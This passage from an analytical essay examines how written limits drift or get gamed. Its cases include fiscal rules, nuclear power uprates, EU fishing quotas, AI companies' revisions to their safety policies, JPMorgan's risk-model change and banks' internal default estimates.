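|---|---|---|---|---|
| All costs equal (1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4.33 |
| No open breach possible (1, ∞, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, with a transparent budget (1, ∞, 3) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| The same, in a recession (3, ∞, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Without a rule, debt would rise by 5 points, so the rule reduces borrowing in every case. The reactor is most like the cases where open breach is impossible, because the verifier blocks it. Blocking open breaches raises hidden borrowing from 0.67 to 1 point but still lowers total borrowing. If the reactor's managers respond the same way, verification would increase the pressure to redefine the limit but still leave the plant safer than a rule that people can break.

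The rule does the most good when tricks are costly. Von Hagen and Wolff also include a fixed cost that a government bears if its tricks come to light, however small they are. In the second case of the table, hiding 1 point cuts the government's total cost from 4 to 2, so a fixed cost above 2 would make it comply fully, and its debt would rise by only 3 points. The benefit also depends on the government having wanted to borrow too much. If it needs to borrow in a recession, the rule makes it cut useful spending and disguise the rest of its borrowing.

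According to von Hagen and Wolff, Milesi-Ferretti's model implies that the best rule is likely to be stricter when governments can use creative accounting. In the table's second case, a treaty meant to keep debt from rising by more than 3 points would need a deficit limit of 1 per cent, and hidden borrowing would then double to 2 points. The same reasoning would favour setting the reactor's limit well below 340 °C to allow for later revisions. Rasmussen expected that sort of excessive margin to deteriorate under pressure.

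In the model, more transparency helps if the budget is very opaque, but once the budget is fairly open, further transparency would leave the government too little room to respond to a downturn. Similarly, a plant that made every revision of the limit very difficult would block some that new measurements justified.

A government has to hide its borrowing again each year, but once the reactor's managers raise S to 355 °C, it stays at that value, and the next proposal starts from there.

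### What European governments did

Governments can hide borrowing because some payments add to debt without counting in the deficit. If a government borrows €1 billion to cover the losses of a state railway, the payment should count as a subsidy and raise the deficit. If the government records it as a purchase of shares instead, the debt still rises by €1 billion but the deficit does not. The stock-flow adjustment is the change in debt minus the deficit. Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014), in *It Isn't Just about Greece*, describe a dispute of this kind in 2002, when the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, challenged Portugal over some €7.4 billion paid to seven public enterprises, including the Lisbon metro.

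These adjustments also have innocent causes, such as changes in exchange rates or the timing of payments. Von Hagen and Wolff therefore reasoned that if governments were using them to get under the 3 per cent limit, the adjustments should have been larger where reported deficits were smaller, but only after the limit took effect. Across the fifteen countries then in the EU, the correlation between adjustments and reported deficits was −0.03 from 1980 to 1997 and −0.53 from 1998 to 2003. Allowing for other influences, they found that after 1998 an adjustment larger by 1 per cent of GDP went with a reported deficit 0.25 points lower.

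The effect was concentrated where the shadow price should be high. Among governments running deficits, the figure was 0.62 points for those whose debt the researchers expected to grow by more than 3 per cent of GDP, and they found no significant effect for the rest. The adjustments also offset almost all of the movement in the cyclical part of the deficit. This fits the model, since cutting a deficit costs most in a recession.

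The rules also seem to have done some good. In one set of estimates, debt growth apart from these adjustments fell by almost three points of GDP, from about 4.5 per cent a year. But the Pact began in the same year for every country, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from other changes in Europe around 1998.

The estimate for governments at the limit is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.29, so the true figure could plausibly be close to zero or above 1. When von Hagen and Wolff dropped Greece from a sample that included surplus years, one of their two methods gave 0.24 instead of 0.51, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. The other method still gave a large effect.

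In *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026) object more broadly that many researchers construct the adjustment incorrectly, so that it includes part of the deficit and is automatically correlated with it. Using the correct definition for 27 countries from 1995 to 2024, they found that the adjustment's correlation with the budget balance shrank from −0.77 to −0.13 and that the adjustment did not predict later budget trouble.

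This does not refute von Hagen and Wolff, who already subtract the whole deficit from the change in debt, as Alves and colleagues recommend. The sign also differs, and since a budget balance is a deficit with its sign reversed, the substitution von Hagen and Wolff found would appear as a positive correlation with the balance. The corrected data do suggest that, over three decades and 27 countries, any substitution is too small or too irregular to dominate the totals. Errors in recording the deficit could also create a negative correlation like von Hagen and Wolff's, because the adjustment subtracts the deficit, but this explanation would have to account for the correlation's absence before 1998.

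Alt and colleagues tested whether budget transparency matters, using data from fourteen EU countries from 1990 to 2007. They found that the Pact increased the adjustments only where budgets were opaque. In those countries the adjustments also grew as elections approached. At the transparency level of Italy and Portugal, each year closer to an election added about 0.5 per cent of GDP to the adjustments, roughly €750 million for Portugal in 2002. More transparent governments generally followed the reporting rules but sometimes broke the deficit limit openly. The results held when Greece was excluded.

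*On the Unintended Consequence of Fiscal Rules* (Arezki, Rota-Graziosi and Le Van, 2026) examines tax breaks as another way around the rules. Tax breaks can serve the same purpose as spending but usually get less scrutiny. In the paper's model, a rule that does not bind has a multiplier of zero and changes nothing, while a binding limit on spending or borrowing leads to more tax breaks. The paper also compares countries that adopted rules between 1990 and 2024 with countries that did not. Revenue lost to tax breaks rose after adoption, but only in countries with strong control of corruption, where the researchers assume the rules bind. Where control was weak, ordinary spending kept rising and governments had less need for a substitute.

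Corruption control is an indirect measure of whether a rule binds. Countries that adopt a rule may also start publishing better records of their tax breaks, which would look like an increase in the breaks themselves. The researchers trimmed the data to check for this and still found the effect.

Rules that set a minimum for revenue did not produce a significant rise in tax breaks. Arezki and colleagues explain that tax breaks reduce revenue, the quantity the rule covers, so a government cannot use them to get around it. A similar check for the reactor might compare the heat entering the cooling water with the most the cooling system can remove. It would detect raising S, cutting h or running outside the scope.

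### Whether constraints themselves erode

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns Rasmussen's diagram into a system dynamics model, a computer simulation in which quantities affect one another through feedback over time. In the model, pressure for better performance makes the boundary of acceptable performance itself drift, until the organisation is "flirting with the margin". The modellers report that, in a variety of scenarios, their simulations reproduce the behaviour Rasmussen described. This shows that the forces he named are enough to cause drift, but not how often real organisations drift, because the modellers built those forces in.

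A much simpler calculation shows how the mechanism could work in the reactor. Suppose that winning each extra degree costs the managers r thousand pounds a day, counting the studies, the arguments and the ill will. They raise the limit until the shadow price falls to r, so

2 − 0.02x = r, which gives x = 100 − 50r.

If r is 1.2, the limit stays at 340 °C. Suppose r falls by 0.1 a year, perhaps because the engineers who set the limit retire and their successors do not know why it matters. The limit then rises by 5 °C a year and reaches 370 °C after six years. The true boundary does not appear in the equation, so nothing in this process would stop the limit at a safe temperature.

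Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a reason to expect such resistance to weaken. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which people at each level of an organisation impose constraints on the level below and need feedback on whether they hold. *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation* applies this approach to company managers, who give a project safety policies, standards and resources and receive status reports, risk assessments and incident reports in return. The paper argues that this control structure often changes over time, so accidents in complex systems frequently involve a migration toward a state where a small deviation can lead to catastrophe.

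Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who calls the process "drift into failure", puts more weight on scarcity and competition. He argues that they subtly influence the many trade-offs that operators and managers make every day, and that the systems are too opaque for people to notice where these trade-offs are leading. He argues that the protective structure, including regulators and inspectors, also drifts. Inspectors work with limited budgets and depend on the company for much of their information, so they can come to share its view of what is normal.

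Both arguments, like Rasmussen's, rely heavily on accident studies. They also concern constraints that people enforce, so at the reactor they apply less to the verifier than to the engineers who maintain S and h, the managers who decide the scope, and the officials who approve changes.

A verified limit gives those officials a written record of every change to S or h, a kind of record that the people responsible for the Herald of Free Enterprise lacked. An inspector can use it to add up six increases of 5 °C, even if each looked minor when the committee approved it. The European evidence suggests that such visibility discourages tricks, but it helps only if somebody adds up the changes.

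## Raising the limit in the specification

The simplest way to run the reactor hotter is to raise S, the highest temperature that the specification allows at the hottest point. If S is raised from 350 to 355 °C, the verifier permits an average of 345 °C instead of 340 °C and enforces the new limit as strictly as the old one.

The managers would make the request, because the company would earn the extra £2.1 million a year. They would pay engineers to write a supporting study, and a committee would judge it. After approval, 345 °C would become the plant's normal temperature and the starting point for the next request. Anyone who wanted to go back to 340 °C would have to justify giving up the extra income.

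Nuclear plants, fishing fleets and AI companies have all worked under written limits that someone later loosened. These cases show how people treat a written limit that costs them money, and S is also a written limit. They cannot show how a proof would change people's behaviour, because no verifier checked compliance with any of these limits.

### Power uprates at American nuclear plants

A US nuclear plant's licence limits how much heat its reactor may produce, and engineers use that limit in many of the analyses that demonstrate the plant's safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, must approve any change to the limit, according to its *Power Uprates* page. To raise it, the owner applies to amend the licence, and the industry calls an approved increase a power uprate. The owner gains from an uprate, but the decision belongs to an agency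 that sells no electricity.

The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists 172 uprates between 1977 and 2021. Together they added 24,089 megawatts of heat, or about 8,030 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of eight large reactors. The table sorts them by type. The sizes and plant changes for the two larger types come from an NRC description of the process, and the review times are the NRC's own goals.

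| Type of uprate | Usual size | What the owner changes | Number approved | Review goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | Instruments that measure the reactor's power more accurately | 73 | 6 months |
| Stretch | 2–7% | Mainly instrument settings | 65 | 9 months |
| Extended | Up to 20% | Major equipment such as turbines, pumps and generators | 34 | 12 months |

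The extended uprates account for about half of the added heat. A list of approvals cannot show how many applications the NRC turned down or how many owners gave up.

Some reactors have gone through the process several times. Peach Bottom 2, in Pennsylvania, received increases of 5 per cent in 1994, 1.62 per cent in 2002, 12.4 per cent in 2014 and 1.66 per cent in 2017, each starting from the level set by the one before. Together they put the reactor about 22 per cent above its original power, more than the largest single uprate on the list.

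This resembles the six increases of 5 °C, but it rests on a better kind of evidence. The NRC requires analyses of the plant at the higher power, and years of running without trouble are not enough. For example, a reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, roughly in proportion to the power at which it was running. After a 20 per cent uprate, the emergency cooling systems have about 20 per cent more of this heat to remove, and the engineers have to show that the systems can do it.

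It is hard to tell from the accident record whether the uprates have made plants less safe. No US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, and the reactors on the list have run for more than 2,000 reactor-years since their first uprates. By the same arithmetic as for the thousand uneventful batches, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a meltdown is below about 0.15 per cent per reactor-year. At that upper limit, the roughly 95 operating reactors would have one meltdown about every seven years.

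The NRC aims for less than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. If uprates had raised the risk to ten times that rate, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing no core damage in 2,000 reactor-years. So regulators' confidence in uprates has to come from the engineering analysis.

The analysis can miss problems. Quad Cities 2, in Illinois, began running at 17.8 per cent higher power in 2002, and within months vibration from the faster steam flow had cracked its steam dryer, which removes water droplets from the steam. The dryer does not cool the fuel, and nobody was hurt, but the owner had to repair and strengthen it.

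Owners want more uprates. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists 32 for 2026 to 2032, totalling about 2,422 megawatts of electricity. In a survey by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, more than 73 per cent of sites expressed interest in uprates, up from 50 per cent a year earlier (NEI, 2024).

An NRC working group has recommended grading the reviews, so that staff would give each part of the safety case a minimal, limited or comprehensive check according to how much the uprate affects it. This saves effort where an uprate makes no difference, but it also makes each request cheaper, so companies will make more of them. Graded reviews could be risky for a reactor on its fourth uprate if staff judged each small increase by its own effect and not by the 22 per cent total.

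### Fishing quotas above scientific advice

In the European Union, the fisheries ministers who set annual catch limits have an interest in raising them. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body, recommends a maximum catch for most of the important fish stocks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, turns this advice into a proposal. The ministers then negotiate for three days and set a legally binding total allowable catch, or quota, for each stock. A minister who accepts a cut has to explain it to fishermen at home.

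In *Landing the blame*, Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016) compared about 1,500 of these decisions with the advice. From 2001 to 2015, ministers exceeded the advice by an average of 20 per cent, or 471,490 tonnes a year, and set about seven in ten quotas above it. Because the advice is a ceiling, the researchers counted a quota below it as a difference of zero, so a low quota for one stock could not offset a high quota for another.

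The scientists' advice implied the deepest cuts for Spain and Portugal, and they ended up furthest above it, at 37 per cent. Across all the countries in the study, the size of the advised change accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in the excess. This is as expected if ministers responded to the shadow price of the limit, although a comparison of fifteen countries cannot rule out the effect of other differences between them. Carpenter and colleagues also cite a study of 1984 to 1992, which found that ministers followed the advice well only when it called for small changes.

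John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said that the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

Ministers often negotiate from the previous year's quota. George Eustice, then the British fisheries minister, presented it as a success that Britain had kept the same quota as the year before for many species. Starting from last year's quota can be dangerous. Suppose a stock of 100,000 tonnes grows by a fifth each year, so scientists advise a catch of 20,000 tonnes to keep the stock steady. Ministers set the quota at 24,000 tonnes, which is 20 per cent too high.

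If they stay 20 per cent above fresh advice each year, the stock shrinks by 4 per cent a year, to about 66,000 tonnes after ten years. If they keep the quota at 24,000 tonnes, the boats take the same amount each year from a stock that grows less each year. The stock falls to about 17,000 tonnes after nine years, and in the tenth there are not enough fish left to fill the quota. The first-year decision is the same in both cases.

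In practice, the overshoot shrank. Carpenter and colleagues found that it fell from 33 per cent in 2001 to 7 per cent in 2015, weighting each stock by its tonnage. The New Economics Foundation, the think tank where two of them worked, made similar calculations. Its *Landing the Blame* (2017) reported a fall from 42 to 12 per cent between 2001 and 2016, and *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas*, a summary of a later edition, reported a fall from 39 to 10 per cent between 2001 and 2019. The starting figures differ because the methods differ.

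The share of quotas set above the advice was slower to fall. It stayed near 70 per cent until 2016, but for 2019 ministers exceeded the advice in 55 of 120 decisions, or 46 per cent, according to Saving Seafood's *UK, Denmark, Ireland quotas well in excess of scientific advice* (2019). Those 55 quotas could still have allowed up to 312,000 tonnes of extra fishing.

A reform that took effect in 2014 may have helped by committing governments to sustainable fishing rates by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest. But most of the fall came before the reform, and progress was not steady afterwards. LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) found that total quotas for 2016 were 13 per cent above the advice, no better than the year before.

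Recovering stocks could also have closed part of the gap without any restraint by ministers. If scientists raise their advice from 20,000 to 24,000 tonnes, a quota of 24,000 goes from 20 per cent above the advice to matching it. Some stocks did begin to recover in these years.

Even so, the fisheries are evidence against the view that pressure on a written limit always pushes it further out. The pressure lasted throughout, and ministers could have given in to it, but the excess fell by more than half by every measure. One likely reason is that scientists outside the negotiation published a new figure each year. Anyone could subtract it from the quota, so a concession made in 2005 did not become the baseline for 2006. The reactor's managers face no such outside check if the only number on file is the current S.

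### AI developers' safety policies

Several AI companies publish policies that describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. These are written commitments rather than verified constraints. No program checks a training run against them, and each company interprets and amends its own policy.

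Anthropic's original policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards required at each to keep risk acceptable (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

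The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delaying development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is also when a pledge to pause would set Anthropic back the most.

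Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change: its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for persuading others to act; governments had moved slowly; and no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the strongest level of security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

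Anthropic also said it had rejected the option of keeping the pledge but defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That would have been the least visible way to move the drift into the definition of what counts as safe. Anthropic instead loosened the limit in public, where critics could see exactly what it had removed.

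The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself in this way.

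The dispute is partly about what a pause by one company would achieve. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each create a 1 per cent chance of disaster a year, about 4 per cent in all. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3 per cent. If its absence makes the other three less careful, raising the chance from each to 1.4 per cent, the total rises to 4.2 per cent. Anthropic's argument holds only if something like the second case is true. It changed the policy based on a forecast, since as late as July 2026 it wrote that the situation it was worried about had not yet arisen.

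OpenAI had already written a similar consideration into its policy. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

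These conditions rule out an unannounced change. But they tie OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the conduct of its least careful rival. A third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's reduced safeguards to justify cutting its own.

Anthropic has kept revising. The table draws on the changelog in version 3.4, and the sorting into columns is a matter of judgement.

| Version | Changes that loosen | Changes that tighten or add |
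|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing after six months of improvements to a model instead of three; no fixed buffer below each threshold | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A further threshold for weapons development |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
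| 3.1, April 2026 | None clear | A statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | An oversight trust can request outside review |
| 3.3, May 2026 | None clear; the threshold for novel weapons changed | None clear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff must receive unredacted reports; AI research threshold narrower | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts |

Version 2.2 narrowed a security standard in the same month that Anthropic first activated it. Until then, the standard had placed little burden on the company. Anthropic's reason for the change was that the danger at this level came much more from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards than from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but a company that examines a requirement closely only when it is about to take effect will tend to notice what it can remove rather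 than what it should add.

The threshold for AI research is evidence in the other direction. It concerns AI speeding up research enough to double the pace of progress. Anthropic adjusted the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it excluded cases in which AI made research much faster but overall progress was steady or slowing. It could have kept adjusting the definition to avoid meeting the threshold, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

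At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the wait could grow over time. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would include similar speed limits for all developers.

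Anthropic slowed down nine months after it dropped the pledge to pause. This counts against the harshest reading of version 3.0, since the pause presumably costs it revenue. But Anthropic chose when to start the pause and can choose when to end it, whereas the old pledge at least gave outsiders a written commitment to hold it to.

### Learning or drift

Defenders of these revisions can say that loosening a limit often just reflects what people have learned. People who set a limit early know little, so they set it low, and most of what they find out later will show that it was too strict.

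If the reactor's engineers think runaway could begin anywhere between 340 and 400 °C, they set the limit at 340 °C. If that range is right, better information can raise the bottom of the range but never lower it, so honest research would lead them only to increase the limit. A limit that only goes up is therefore not proof of drift.

Some of Anthropic's revisions look like this kind of learning. It replaced its three-month testing schedule because the schedule had pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of developing better ones. It also decided that reaching an early threshold, for models that could copy themselves and operate independently, should lead to further tests rather than the stricter safeguards it had originally required.

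Raising a limit is learning rather than drift when the evidence concerns the region the new limit would open. One check is whether the evidence would have looked different if the danger began in that region. The thousand good batches at 340 °C would have looked the same if runaway began between 340 and 345 °C, so the chance that it does stays at about 8 per cent.

Now suppose the engineers build a small test vessel and run it at 345 °C. If runaway begins at or below that temperature, the test shows it 95 per cent of the time, and if not, the test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the vessel behaves well, the chance that runaway begins in the new region falls to

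(0.083 × 0.05) / (0.083 × 0.05 + 0.917 × 0.95) ≈ 0.5 per cent.

One afternoon's test in the small vessel has given the engineers evidence they could not get from a thousand batches. The result applies to the large vessel only if the two behave alike, which the engineers would have to check.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues make a similar demand of AI developers. They argue that companies should treat earlier successful releases as precedent rather than proof, and that each more capable generation of models needs its own safety evidence. The title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the booster seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept. By the night before the launch,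 the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe.

Reviewers who have evidence about each small change can also miss the total change. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX airliner to push the nose down in rare, steep climbs. Barkett and colleagues describe how the company gradually gave the software more authority and made it rely on a single sensor, with each change assessed as acceptable. Faulty sensor readings then set off the software on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both aircraft crashed. These cases show that drift can pass a review process, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose famous disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly.

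It also matters whether the person who sets the limit gains from raising it. Suppose that a limit of 345 °C would bring the reactor company £21 million over ten years, and that a runaway would cost £5 billion, of which the company would pay £500 million and its neighbours and the public the rest. The company can expect to gain if the chance of a runaway over that period is below 4.2 per cent, but if everyone's losses are counted, the chance would have to be below 0.42 per cent to justify the higher limit.

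Before the test, both would refuse the increase. After one good result, with the chance at about 0.5 per cent, the company would approve it and the neutral judge would still refuse. A good result from a second, independent test would cut the chance to about 0.03 per cent, and both would approve. The two can disagree without either being dishonest, because the company accepts a higher chance and so stops testing sooner.

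Fort Calhoun, a nuclear plant in Nebraska, came close to satisfying both conditions. In January 2004 the NRC approved raising its power limit from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat, based on a more accurate flow meter. The supplier then warned that the meter might not be accurate enough. The owner had not yet used the extra power, and on 7 May it asked to go back to 1,500 megawatts. The NRC agreed a week later. The increase had depended on a specific measurement, so when that measurement came into doubt, it was clear that the increase had to be reversed.

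Evidence of this kind is harder to find for an AI company's pledge to pause. Much of Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge concerned rivals and governments, and neither affects how dangerous a given Claude model is. Its argument that pausing alone could raise the overall risk is at least about safety, but no test comparable to the small vessel exists for it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them in consultation with the trust, so the company that the limit restricts also decides whether to change it.

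Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, to counter drift, promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because the company cannot meet it. The first test of this promise will come when Anthropic misses a goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old wording of goals that the company has completed or changed, so readers can compare the versions.

A neutral regulator can err too. It earns nothing from a hotter reactor and takes the blame if the reactor explodes, so it may turn down increases that the evidence supports. In the example, a regulator that insisted on a third test after two good ones would cost the company about £2.1 million for each year of delay and remove very little risk.

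## Changing the world model so that more behaviour passes

The reactor's managers can also get a higher temperature without changing the specification. If engineers cut the world model's allowance for hot spots from 10 °C to 5 °C, the verifier permits an average of 345 °C instead of 340 °C, and someone who reads only the safety rule won't see the change.

Suppose the engineers set the allowance when the vessel was new. Their probes showed that the hottest point was typically 2 °C above the average, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Three standard deviations above the typical value gave 5 °C, which they doubled to 10 °C because they expected deposits to build up on the cooling surfaces and make the temperature less even. Some years later a consultant repeats the measurements, gets the same results and recommends 5 °C. The consultant's measurements are correct, and the revision removes only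 the doubling, which covered what nobody had measured.

Even without any deposits, 5 °C is not a true maximum. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one in 740 exceeds it, or about one a month for a probe that takes hourly readings. Hot spots may also grow as the plant runs hotter, and measurements at 340 °C would not show that.

Unlike a higher limit, a mistaken revision of the model misleads people about how hot the hottest point can get. If the managers raise S to 355 °C, the specification correctly shows that the hottest point can reach 355 °C. If they cut the allowance for hot spots to 5 °C when it should be 10 °C, the hottest point can also reach 355 °C, but the specification still gives 350 °C and the verifier records no breach.

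### Halving the estimated error

The guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, from Dalrymple and colleagues, allows for mistakes in the model, but somebody has to estimate ε, the chance of an error at each step. Suppose a regulator wants at least 90 per cent. The longest run that qualifies is

n = ln 0.9 / ln(1 − ε), or roughly 0.105 / ε.

The permitted run is almost exactly inversely proportional to ε, so halving the estimate of ε roughly doubles the run. The last column below gives the number of steps without a model error needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that ε is as low as claimed.

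| Estimated error per step (ε) | Steps allowed at 90% | Guarantee over 1,053 steps | Error-free steps needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,053 | 90.0% | about 30,000 |
| 0.00005 | 2,107 | 94.9% | about 60,000 |
| 0.00001 | 10,535 | 99.0% | about 300,000 |

If a step is one day, the first row allows just under three years of running and the second nearly six. The company could still run for only 1,053 days and get a stronger guarantee, but the regulator asked only for 90 per cent.

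A count of errors cannot show which row is right. Each step of guaranteed operation needs about 28 error-free steps to support it, so the first row would need 82 years of daily records. After a thousand days, a plant with an ε of 0.0001 has a 90.5 per cent chance of a clean record, and one with half that error rate has a 95.1 per cent chance. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish the two estimates. Engineers have to choose between them by judgement, and choosing the lower one doubles the permitted operation.

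The formula is fairly robust, and the weak point is ε. Errors on different days may not be independent, since a model that is wrong about deposits will be wrong about them every day. But even without independence, the guarantee is at least 1 − nε, which is 89.5 per cent for the first row.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

In January 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase replaced a risk model while one of its trading units, the Chief Investment Office, was over its limit (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*). The office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Part of its money was in the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of derivatives whose value depended on whether companies would repay their debts.

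The bank limited the unit's value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on 95 trading days out of 100. VaR does not appear in the accounts, so staff must calculate it with a model of how prices move and how the positions move together. The VaR limit resembles the reactor's, since both set a fixed maximum for a calculated number.

In January the unit's VaR exceeded its usual limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million for four days running. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million, with the approval of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. At the end of the month, it introduced a new VaR model for the portfolio. The unit's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the unit had not halved its positions.

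Raising the bank-wide limit by 12 per cent required the chief executive's signature, and the increase had an expiry date. The model change had no expiry date and halved the unit's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. Without it, the unit would have had to cut its positions by more than a quarter to get back under its $95 million limit. With the new model, it could expand them by more than 40 per cent, if risk grew in proportion to size.

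The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. By the end of 2012 it had lost at least $6.2 billion.

The bank had a respectable reason for the new model, since its staff thought the old one overstated the risk. Its model reviewers approved the replacement, which ran on spreadsheets that people filled by copying and pasting. JPMorgan's own task force (2013) later found that one spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the result was 4.8 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent. The task force thought this error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

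In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter, from $67 million to $129 million. The incentive matters even if nobody made the spreadsheet mistake on purpose. The mistake lasted for months because it halved the VaR, whereas the traders would have had every reason to look immediately for one that doubled it.

The model change was probably not enough to cause the loss by itself. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and trading continued. A bank that ignored those limits might have ignored a VaR breach too. A verifier would have stopped the trades, and changing the model would then have been one of the few ways left to keep trading.

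### Banks that estimate their own risk

JPMorgan is only one bank, chosen because it lost so much money. Germany offers a better test of whether people skew the models that constrain them, because regulators there let many banks use their own models and economists could compare the results.

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. A committee of supervisors in Basel agrees the international rules, which traditionally required capital equal to 8 per cent of a loan's risk-weighted value. Under the original version, an ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 per cent, so a €100 million loan needed €8 million of capital. The weight was the same for safe and risky companies, and since risky companies pay more interest, banks had a reason to prefer them.

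The second version, Basel II, was meant to correct this. From 2007, German banks could apply to calculate the weights from their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default within a year. Supervisors examined each model before approving it, and banks had to show that they had already used it internally for three years. Banks then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not match actual defaults.

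*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies 1,603 banks. Only 45 of them adopted the model-based approach, but those 45 accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors could not examine every model at once, so for several years an adopting bank's estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its portfolios but not yet for others.

This allowed a comparison of two banks' estimates for the same borrower. Both banks estimate the chance that the company defaults within a year, so their answers should be similar, but a lower estimate reduces the capital requirement at only one of them. For the same company in the same year, the estimates used to set capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that were not. That cut the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent, so the same capital could support 14 to 21 per cent more lending.

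The lower estimates were not more accurate. Behn, Haselmann and Vig's 2015 draft found that they fell 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used the actual rates, the capital required for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent, higher. The underestimate appeared in every year up to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, so a single bad year does not explain it.

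The banks charged higher interest on the loans with the optimistic estimates, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky. Interest rates are weaker evidence than the estimates, because the researchers had to infer the rates from repayment schedules and company accounts, which they could do for only a fraction of the loans. A bank with little competition might also charge more for a safe loan. But local competition does not obviously explain why the underestimates were largest where they saved the most capital, at banks that were short of it and for low-risk borrowers, whose risk weights fall steeply as the estimate falls.

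The portfolios that changed over first did differ from the others, but the difference should have helped the models, because banks began with the portfolios for which they had the best data.

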